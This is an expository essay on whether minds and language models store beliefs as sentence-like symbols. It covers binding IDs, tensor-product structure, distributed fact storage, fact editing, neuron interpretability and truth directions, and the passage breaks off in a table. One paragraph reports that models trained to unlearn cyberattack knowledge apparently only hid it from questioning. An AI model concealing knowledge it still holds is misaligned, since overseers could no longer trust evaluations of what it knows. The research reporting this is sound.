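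Later experiments examined what these records contain. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found that the advantage remained when the first display contained a word such as "fish" and the second a picture of a fish, so the record includes something more abstract than an image. Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez asked people to remember the colours and orientations of several triangles. People often forgot a triangle's colour but remembered its orientation, or the reverse, as one would expect if memory stored the two separately. These results suggest that visual memory of objects has discrete constituents and abstract content.

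The evidence for logical operators comes from reasoning by elimination. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants aged 12 and 19 months films of two objects with identical tops. Both objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top was visible. When the other object came into view, an observer could work out what was in the cup. The infants looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. Their pupils also widened more when the deduction became possible than they did in similar films that required no deduction.

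Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues tested monkeys in 2021 with two pairs of cups. They hid food in one cup of each pair, then showed the monkey that one cup was empty. That cup's partner was certain to hold food, while each cup in the other pair had an even chance. If the monkeys had only avoided the empty cup, they would have picked its partner a third of the time, but they picked it more often.

The psychologist Susan Carey, who had earlier worked with Shilpa Mody to give children the four-cup test, argued in a commentary that there is still no good evidence of such deductions in creatures without language. An infant might picture one object in the cup, see that object somewhere else, and then picture the other one, which would require no symbol for "or" or "not". Other commentators suggested that the language of thought is one source of models among several, and that it can be a useful simplification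 of mental processes that do not fully meet its requirements.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum accept many formats, which also makes their case harder to test. If maps and images can share some of the six properties, evidence for only one or two may fit a map or an image just as well. In their reply, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), they describe their view as a working hypothesis and point to many specific questions for experiments over the next decade. That description is fair. The experiments on object files make a good case for separate parts and abstract content, but the case for logical operators, which are harder to find in pictures and maps, is weaker.

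### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although few have ever considered the matter. The example is usually credited to Daniel Dennett. They also believe that zebras do not wear raincoats or bowler hats, and the list could go on forever. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A brain cannot store a separate sentence for each of these, so if they are all beliefs, a belief does not always require its own symbol in the head.

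Defenders of inner sentences, such as Hartry Field, reply that people store only a core of beliefs. The rest are tacit: they follow from the core so obviously that the person would accept them at once. Someone who has stored the beliefs that clothes are things people make and wear, and that wild animals live without human help, can work out whether wild zebras wear clothes as soon as the question comes up.

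This reply is plausible, but it changes the theory so that believing something sometimes means only being able to produce a symbol for it quickly, rather than already having one. That ability is a disposition of the kind Eric Schwitzgebel takes belief to be. Defenders of the theory also have to say how quick and obvious the derivation must be, because all the theorems of geometry follow from its axioms, but a pupil who has learned the axioms does not yet believe the theorems. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would differ between a pupil and a professor. It is also unclear whether the person believed the thing all along or only came to believe it when someone asked.

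Fodor's theory also has difficulty explaining action. The postman sets off for the station without stopping to consider whether it has moved overnight. We would naturally say that he goes that way partly because he believes it has not moved. If his brain never produced a symbol with that content, the belief cannot have caused his walk in the way the theory requires. Fodor's defenders can say that the brain derived the symbol without the postman noticing, or that his stored belief about where the station is was enough, without the further belief, to explain his route. The second answer seems better, but it means that ordinary explanations of what people do sometimes cite beliefs that played no part in causing it.

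### Binding a name to a country

Suppose a language model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in France." A probe might find that the concepts Greg, Laura, Italy and France are all active, but the same four would be active if Greg lived in France and Laura in Italy. To represent who lives where, the model has to link each name to the right country. Researchers call this linking binding. Since these facts come from the text and not from training, the links must be in the activations.

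Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID. The model adds one vector to its activations for "Greg" and a matching vector to its activations for "Italy", and a different pair of vectors to those for "Laura" and "France". In symbols, the state for a name e in pair k is

Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

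where f(e) stands for the name and b(k) is the tag. The state for a country has the same form. When a question about Greg arrives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they gave the model LLaMA sentences about two people and two countries, and asked which city each person lived in. It was right at least 99 per cent of the time. They then swapped only the tags on the two countries. The model gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, because it matched each person with the other one's country. Swapping the tags on the names as well restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Changes of the same kind with random vectors had almost no effect.

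In longer lists, models use several methods to bind paired items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 pairs. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model can use the pair's position in the list. This method works well near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of one model's behaviour. The models also used the word in the question ("pie") to find its partner, and a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three methods predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

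Researchers can use binding to read whole propositions from a model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, trained one probe to find names and others to find attributes such as jobs. They then matched names to attributes by comparing them in the part of the activations that marks which items belong together, and picking the most similar pairs. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." they recovered WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The method also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, although they trained the probes only on simple English templates.

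Chalmers considers this suggestive but highly regimented, because researchers must decide beforehand which kinds of proposition to look for. In addition, a matching tag shows only that Greg and Italy belong together. To distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg misses Italy", a model must also represent the relation.

### Symbolic structure in neural networks

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a small transformer. They trained it on many miniature languages, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a blue disc and "fep blicket" means three blue discs, then "blicket" means "three times". The network received a set of such examples and had to interpret a new combination, such as "kiki blicket".

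Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this network on 100 new strings in the same kind of language that Lake and Baroni had used for their tests. For each string, they tried every way of assigning words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. It could interpret one complicated string correctly but often failed when a different colour word replaced the first word. On the altered string, its accuracy was 62 per cent when the word it had to generalise to meant green, and 16 per cent when that word meant yellow.

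The training languages included only operations that produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without any rules of length four, those versions could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times. It would be very surprising if people failed this way. But the results come from one small design, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

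McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside networks instead. Smolensky, who is one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a way of putting symbols into vectors in the late 1980s. Each word has a vector, and so does each role, such as subject or object. Suppose that Ann is (1, 2) and Bill is (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) both for "Ann thanked Bill" and for "Bill thanked Ann". So Smolensky first multiplies each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a small table, and then adds the tables. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "Ann thanked Bill" gives a table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), while "Bill thanked Ann" gives (3, 1) and (1, 2). Writing f for the word vectors, r for the role vectors and ⊗ for this multiplication, the full formula is

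E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where W and b are fixed numbers that convert the table into a vector of the right size.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal states of small networks and seven large language models. They then replaced the real states with the ones the formula produced. In their most detailed test, they did this to OpenAI's GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. On every task, its accuracy fell by an average of at most 2.4 percentage points.

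They could also edit single parts of the representation. When the input was "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, this worked 90 per cent of the time.

Most of what the two 2026 papers report is compatible, although they sound opposed. Goodale and Mascarenhas measured whether a network gives correct answers to new combinations, while McCoy and colleagues measured how networks represent inputs that they mostly handle well. McCoy and colleagues' formula could usually predict a network's state for a word in a role that they had left out when fitting the formula, but the network's own training had not excluded those combinations. They accept that networks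 often do badly on combinations that are new to them. For example, a network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often makes mistakes when the word is an object. They suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for combinations they have encountered.

The papers disagree about what follows. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks without special built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain why minds are systematic. Their tests do not support such a broad claim about behaviour, and the edits to GPT-OSS are evidence against it. Their point about explanation is stronger. Finding symbolic structure in a trained network helps explain why that network treats "Ann" and "Bill" alike, but its design did not guarantee that it would.

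In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary words. They changed the part of each network's state that recorded which pattern it was following, and counted how often its answer switched to fit the other pattern. With 200 training examples the answer almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. A larger vocabulary and more rules had similar effects. The network's design mattered much less, and even a simple network without attention developed the same mechanism.

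In one condition, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. These networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but the edits hardly affected them. When the vocabulary was small, they also failed once the words changed places, much like the punctate minds that Fodor and Pylyshyn said do not exist. Varied experience might therefore explain why people are systematic, without any built-in symbols. Russin and colleagues similarly suggest that training on varied text teaches a language model how to learn new combinations. However, language models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so children may still need something built in.

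It is debatable whether what McCoy and colleagues found amounts to sentences in the network. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that Smolensky's method only simulates language-like structure, because the original parts do not survive the multiplication and addition. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such parts are not really present in the state and so cannot cause anything. The edits to GPT-OSS weaken that objection, since removing one part and adding another changed the output as one would expect of a real constituent.

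McCoy and colleagues themselves think networks only approximate symbol systems. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the state of GPT-OSS at the final full stop. This second network got 71 per cent of sentences exactly right from the real states and 96 per cent from the tidier versions produced by the formula. The real states evidently have the structure the formula describes, but also contain a good deal of noise or something else.

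## Facts stored across a whole network

Binding tags and the edits to GPT-OSS concern activations, but a network keeps most of what it has learned in its weights. If the mind held its beliefs as sentences, it would store each one as a separate item. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some neural networks do not store information as separate items, and that if human memory works the way those networks do, beliefs do not exist.

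Their target was folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They held that it assumes propositional modularity, which has three parts. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are also semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, which people use to predict what someone will think next. Finally, a belief can influence what a person thinks or does on one occasion and have no effect on another.

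Ramsey and his co-authors explain the last part with Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells Clouseau he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have been enough for him to conclude this. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used, even if nobody ever finds out.

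Most computer models of memory before the 1980s revival of neural networks stored each fact separately. In a semantic network, for example, which is a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, each proposition has its own node. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else.

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen short propositions about animals were true. Ten were true and six were false. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs coded the animal and the last eight the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in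 the training set.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences was recognisably the belief that fish have eggs, even though B stores that fact and A does not. This kind of storage is called distributed, because each fact depends on many weights and each weight helps to store many facts. Storage is local when one unit, or a small group, holds one item. The third input unit, for instance, is on only for fish, so its four weights affect every judgement about fish. Since the network uses all its hidden units for every judgement, Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur had contributed to its judgement that cats do.

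Ramsey and colleagues added that people who believe that dogs have fur are supposed to have something psychological in common. Networks A and B both store that fact, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists, but the researchers saw nothing in the weights that all these networks would share.

Concluding that beliefs do not exist takes a further step. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody infers that those planets were unreal. Chemists did give up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to release, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that telling the two kinds of case apart is a judgement call. They concluded that beliefs are like phlogiston if distributed networks turn out to be the best account of human memory, but they did not argue that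 this condition holds.

The comparison between A and B is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would usually differ throughout as well. The scattered differences therefore can't be attributed to the extra fact. Someone could even have taught Network A that fish have eggs by changing only the eight weights that lead from the ninth and tenth input units. Those units are on for "eggs" and off in all sixteen original propositions, so the network's answers to those propositions would have stayed exactly the same.

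### Replies on behalf of belief

Some critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (on a scale of 100), and every proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they hardly ever think about it. Others proposed that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts as long as a belief does. Ramsey and colleagues objected that the Clouseau case requires one disposition to be active while another is inactive, which is impossible because all the dispositions rest on the same weights.

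Ramsey and colleagues took another objection more seriously. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking there, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. A network might hold propositions in a similarly hidden way. They conceded that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show it.

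Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that this reasoning is invalid. A stored proposition can still have effects when no separate part of a network holds it, because a structure spread over many weights can be a cause too. Egan compares this to how geneticists treat the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a single cause of the disease, although its chemical structure may not count as a single thing in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be separate items in everyday psychology but not in the theory of networks. Egan also mentions a very simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, that allows a single representation to be added or deleted.

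Egan is right that spread-out things can be causes. But geneticists can reasonably call a gene a single cause because they can compare people who have it with people who don't. To say the same of a stored belief, researchers would want to be able to remove or change it without altering other beliefs.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

Language models now offer a way to test this, because they hold many facts and researchers can alter their weights. After the attention step, each layer of a transformer passes every token's vector through a small network with one row of hidden units, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP. Researchers usually call these hidden units the model's neurons. A neuron's incoming weights act as a key, since it responds strongly to vectors that match them. Its outgoing weights act as a value, a vector that the neuron adds to the token's vector in proportion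 to its activation. This description comes from 2021 work by Mor Geva and colleagues. *Darkness Visible* (2026) summarises that work and a later finding that MLPs in the middle layers promote the correct attribute.

Suppose a model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The early layers combine the pieces of the name into one vector, at the name's last token, that represents the landmark. MLPs in the following layers respond to that vector by adding others that encode what the model has learned about the tower, including its location in Paris. Attention then brings the location to the end of the prompt, because the words "in the city of" call for a city, and the last layers turn it into a high probability for "Paris".

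The simplest memory of this sort is a single table of numbers, and it can be worked by hand. Let the key for the Eiffel Tower be (0.6, 0.8) and the key for the Colosseum (0.8, −0.6). Let Paris be (1, 2) and Rome (2, −1). To store a fact, multiply each number in the value by each number in the key, as in Smolensky's method for combining words with roles. The Eiffel Tower's fact gives a table with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), and the Colosseum's gives (1.6, −1.2) and (−0.8, 0.6). The memory is their sum:

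W = (2.2, −0.4)
  (0.4, 2.2)

Looking up the Eiffel Tower means multiplying each row by the tower's key, entry by entry, and adding the products. The first row gives 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which represents Paris. The Colosseum's key gives (2, −1), which represents Rome.

All four numbers in W help store both facts, so the storage is as distributed as it could be. Yet subtracting the Eiffel Tower's table from W removes only that fact. The Eiffel Tower's key then gives (0, 0), while the Colosseum's key still gives Rome. The facts can be separated this way because their keys are at right angles, so neither key retrieves anything stored under the other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that this kind of hidden separateness would damage their case.

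A table this size has room for only two such keys. A third key must overlap with at least one of them, and the facts are then no longer independent. For example, Big Ben could be added with the key (1, 0) and the value London, (−2, 1). Looking up Big Ben then gives (0.2, 1.4), a blend of all three cities. Multiplying this result by each city's vector, number by number, and adding the products gives a score for how closely each city matches. Paris scores 3, London 1 and Rome −1, so the lookup returns Paris for Big Ben. Deleting the fact about the Eiffel Tower changes that answer to London.

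Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, call the part of a result that comes from the right fact the signal, and the part that comes from the others cross-talk. (A Hebbian memory is one built up by adding such tables.) They worked out how much a layer can hold before cross-talk drowns the signal. Their layer has m hidden units, each of which multiplies two weighted sums together, and works on vectors of length d. If it stores F facts under keys and values that point in random directions, the right answer beats its closest rival by at least

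1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where C is a constant. The number of weights is proportional to m times d. It therefore has to grow in step with F log F to keep this quantity above zero, so doubling the number of facts takes slightly more than twice the weights.

If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, no other design could beat that rate. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so a thousand such facts need about 10,000 bits however they are arranged. In a model whose vectors have 1,000 numbers, a neuron reserved for a single fact would be extremely wasteful, because it would use 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones to record those 10 bits. Garcia and colleagues point out that language models have been found to store facts at close to the best possible rate, which a scheme of one neuron per fact cannot reach. When a network must store many facts, spreading them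 out is therefore worth some cross-talk.

The layer also has to work with inexact keys, because attention supplies only an approximate one. In the researchers' tests, a transformer could use the stored facts reliably only when the right answers scored well above the alternatives. The calculations apply to layers that the researchers constructed and placed in one-layer transformers. Their best construction needed about 6 to 10 times as many weights as an ordinarily trained layer to hold the same facts.

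### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues popularized fact editing with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, using a method they called causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt about, say, the Eiffel Tower and recorded its activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the name, so it no longer gave the right answer. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one of the recorded activations each time, to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name had a large effect, and the MLPs there seemed responsible for much of it.

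They then treated the outgoing weights of one of those MLPs as a table like W. The key was the pattern of neuron activity that the name "Eiffel Tower" produced. They searched for a value that would make the model answer "Rome", and changed the table so that the key retrieved this value. In the toy memory, the same edit adds to W the difference between Rome and Paris, multiplied by the Eiffel Tower's key. This changes all four numbers in W but not the location it gives for the Colosseum. The real edit worked on many rewordings of the prompt and left most other facts unchanged. For a while it seemed that each fact was stored in a specific place in the network.

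The edit does not work in reverse, however. A model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome is no more likely to mention the tower when someone asks for landmarks in Rome. Ordinary training leaves a similar gap. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on many celebrities and their parents. It named the parent from the celebrity 79 per cent of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. The researchers built an MLP that could recover any one of a subject, a relation and an answer from the other two. It used separate neurons for each direction. One neuron went from subject and relation to answer and another from answer and relation to subject, so changing one would leave the other as it was.

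The edit also depends on wording, because the model computes the key from the words in its input. "The iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 exhibition" may not produce the same key as "Eiffel Tower", and if it doesn't, the model will still answer Paris. The edit can also affect answers it shouldn't. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reported in 2023 that mentioning an edited subject just before an unrelated question could pull the model's answer towards the new fact. Even if an edit works for every rewording tested, it might remain unclear whether the model believes the new fact.

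*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, reported the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that a fact has an address in the network. The paper compared, fact by fact, how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing where to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. This can happen because every layer adds its output to the same running vector. A strong enough push towards Rome in one layer can outweigh the push towards Paris from another, so the edit can succeed even if the old fact is still stored.

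Attempts to make models forget run into the same difficulty. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to lose dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Someone who only questioned the models would conclude that they had forgotten, but by the everyday standard that applies to Henry, this is closer to withholding knowledge than to forgetting it.

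Garcia and colleagues avoided these problems by replacing a whole MLP. They trained a one-layer transformer on made-up sentences about books and their authors, with all the facts stored in one MLP, and then swapped in a new MLP that stored a revised list. When a tenth of the facts were changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of learning the new facts, keeping the unchanged ones and handling rewording. The best rival method, which edited the existing weights, scored 0.550. But the swap requires the complete list of facts, which nobody has for a large language model. The result is good evidence that a layer can hold the facts, but provides little evidence about how easily a single fact can be removed.

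### Neurons with one main job

For some years, most researchers thought individual neurons were unreadable, as one might expect if facts are spread over many of them. According to the leading explanation, called superposition, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts share a neuron wherever they will not interfere. As recently as April 2026, *Darkness Visible* sorted the neurons in one layer of a language model into 27 readable on their own and about 3,040 that were "entangled".

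In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture is mostly wrong. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a separate "neuron pole". His preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90 per cent of these poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks that neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have often developed in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

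The best-known example of a neuron that seemed to respond to unrelated things was one in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a new interpretation, that the neuron detects pointed shapes. The neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata himself says. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose and that several of his examples still mix unrelated things, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi notes that this figure is not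 directly comparable with the later 90 per cent, so the jump between them can overstate the progress. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim less subjectively. The researchers wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and had a second model use them to predict where the neurons would fire. The second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they tested raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

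A neuron can be readable without storing a single fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. Its role is clear, but it contributes to two unrelated facts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

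This removes much of the conflict between the two pictures. A fact can be distributed over neurons that each have a clear meaning, much as a sentence is spread over words that also occur in other sentences. Larger models seem to spread facts over more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

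Some facts do seem to be stored locally. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons that respond to one person or thing however the prompt describes it. In the model they studied most closely, suppressing one such "entity cell" stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but did not affect its recall of others. For most entities, activating the cell was enough to make the model recall the right facts even when the text did not mention the entity. These cells were mostly in early layers, so they may be where the model recognises what the text is about, while the facts themselves are spread over later layers. That would fit what Shone and Dunlap found.

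### How separate stored facts are

It makes sense to ask which stored fact played a part in a language model's answer, and researchers have ways of finding out. Suppose that a model, given the butler's story, concludes that he is lying. Researchers can check whether neurons to do with the train were active, suppress them and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on the hotel, or on both facts, so they would also have to suppress the hotel neurons, and then the two sets together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did something comparable for a simpler chain of reasoning, and found small sets of neurons that carry the step from a city to its state. Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 that it made no sense to ask which stored fact a distributed network had used. Their Network A, which had only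 four hidden units, may well have been as tangled as they believed, but their argument fails as a general claim about distributed storage.

This evidence also weakens the case for propositional modularity. Most of what researchers can switch on and off in a language model is larger or smaller than a single belief. Suppressing an entity cell removes everything the model knows about a person, whereas Henry forgot only one thing about his keys. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location changes less than a belief, because it affects what the model says when given the tower's name but not which prompts lead the model to name the tower. A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would also mention it when listing the sights of Rome.

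How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads folk psychology. Egan observes that people don't lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can ring him. Common sense requires beliefs to be separate enough for people to explain and predict each other by citing them singly, but a store with some cross-talk can meet that requirement without giving each belief its own place. Fodor's theory comes closer to requiring separate places, at least for the core of beliefs that his defenders say people store. Even for those beliefs, the weights and the activations may differ in format. A language model that retrieves Greg's birthplace from weights that serve thousands of other facts might still use a tag to tie the answer to Greg once the fact is active.

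## Representing a claim and believing it

A language model that links Greg to Italy has represented the claim that Greg lives there, but it may not treat the claim as true. The text it is processing could be a novel, or Greg could be lying. People also hold claims in mind without believing them. A juror can understand a witness's story and remember it all week without deciding whether it is true.

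Belief is one of the attitudes a thinker can take to a proposition, alongside wanting, fearing and supposing. According to Williams and colleagues, how AI systems might realise such differences is under-investigated. Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. In an example from Chalmers, someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 in rain.

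### Whose belief it is

In Fodor's theory, a sentence in the head is a belief if the rest of the mind uses it as one. A system could do this by marking each content as believed, wanted or supposed. It could also leave the contents unmarked and have another process select which to use.

Language models seem to use the second arrangement for beliefs they attribute to other people. A capable model given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" answers "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, found that changing a small part of the model's state changed the colour in its answers about Anna's belief. The same kind of change during a question about the real cup moved that answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way in three models. This part of the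 state therefore held a colour without recording whether it was the one Anna believed or the real one. A separate part of the state, at the end of the question, selected which colour the model would report.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, an earlier paper from 2024, reported that probes on parts of a model's attention step could predict different characters' belief states more than 75 per cent of the time.

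A probe that finds "the cup is blue" in a model's activations does not show that the model believes the cup is blue. Even "in reality it is red" is only a claim in the text about an imaginary cup. To find what a model itself believes, researchers have to look for a state that functions as belief more generally.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and the prospect of winning it may not influence the model's answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a way of tagging sentences as true or false that helps determine its output. They set four standards for a belief representation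 of this kind, which it can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the beliefs researchers read from the state should mostly be true on subjects where the model has had every chance to learn the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that fell short of this. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent of the time once the test included sentences with "not".

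*Coherence* means that the beliefs should fit together logically and stay the same when a claim is reworded. A state fails if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. A state should also give sensible results for sentences built with "and" or "not".

*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state should work on every subject. A state that separates true from false claims about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for researchers' benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them with a single probe.

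*Use* means that the model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper, and researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. If no such shift changes what the model does, the state fails the standard, however accurate it is. This is harder to test than the Othello network's use of its board, because what someone does with a belief also depends on what they want. For example, an honest adviser and a swindler both benefit from having true beliefs, but they say different things.

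Accuracy is the most debatable of the four, since someone brought up on falsehoods still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, but thought that too hard to test in a model that has read much of the internet. They treat accuracy as a way to find the right state, which researchers can then use to look for false beliefs. This is a sensible method, but it means accuracy is better understood as evidence of belief than as part of what belief is.

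*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) reports a test of all four. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, and pushing the models' activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour.

### Finding a direction for truth

The usual candidate for a belief-like state in a language model is a "truth direction", a direction in the space of activations along which true statements differ from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found one by running models on many statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", recording the activations at the full stop, and subtracting the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones.

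Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the method works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the first number measures how closely the model associates the city with the country, the second measures whether the statement is true, and the researchers begin with the first four statements below. The true ones average (2, 1) and the false ones (−2, −1), so the direction is (4, 2). A statement's score is 4 times its first number plus 2 times its second, and a positive score means "true".

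| Statement | True? | Activations | Score with (4, 2) | Score with (0, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | (3, 1) | 14 | 2 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | (1, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−3, −1) | −14 | −2 |
| Tokyo is in France | No | (−1, −1) | −6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (−3, 1) | −10 | 2 |
| Tokyo is not in France | Yes | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
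| Paris is not in France | No | (3, −1) | 10 | −2 |
| Tokyo is not in Japan | No | (1, −1) | 2 | −2 |

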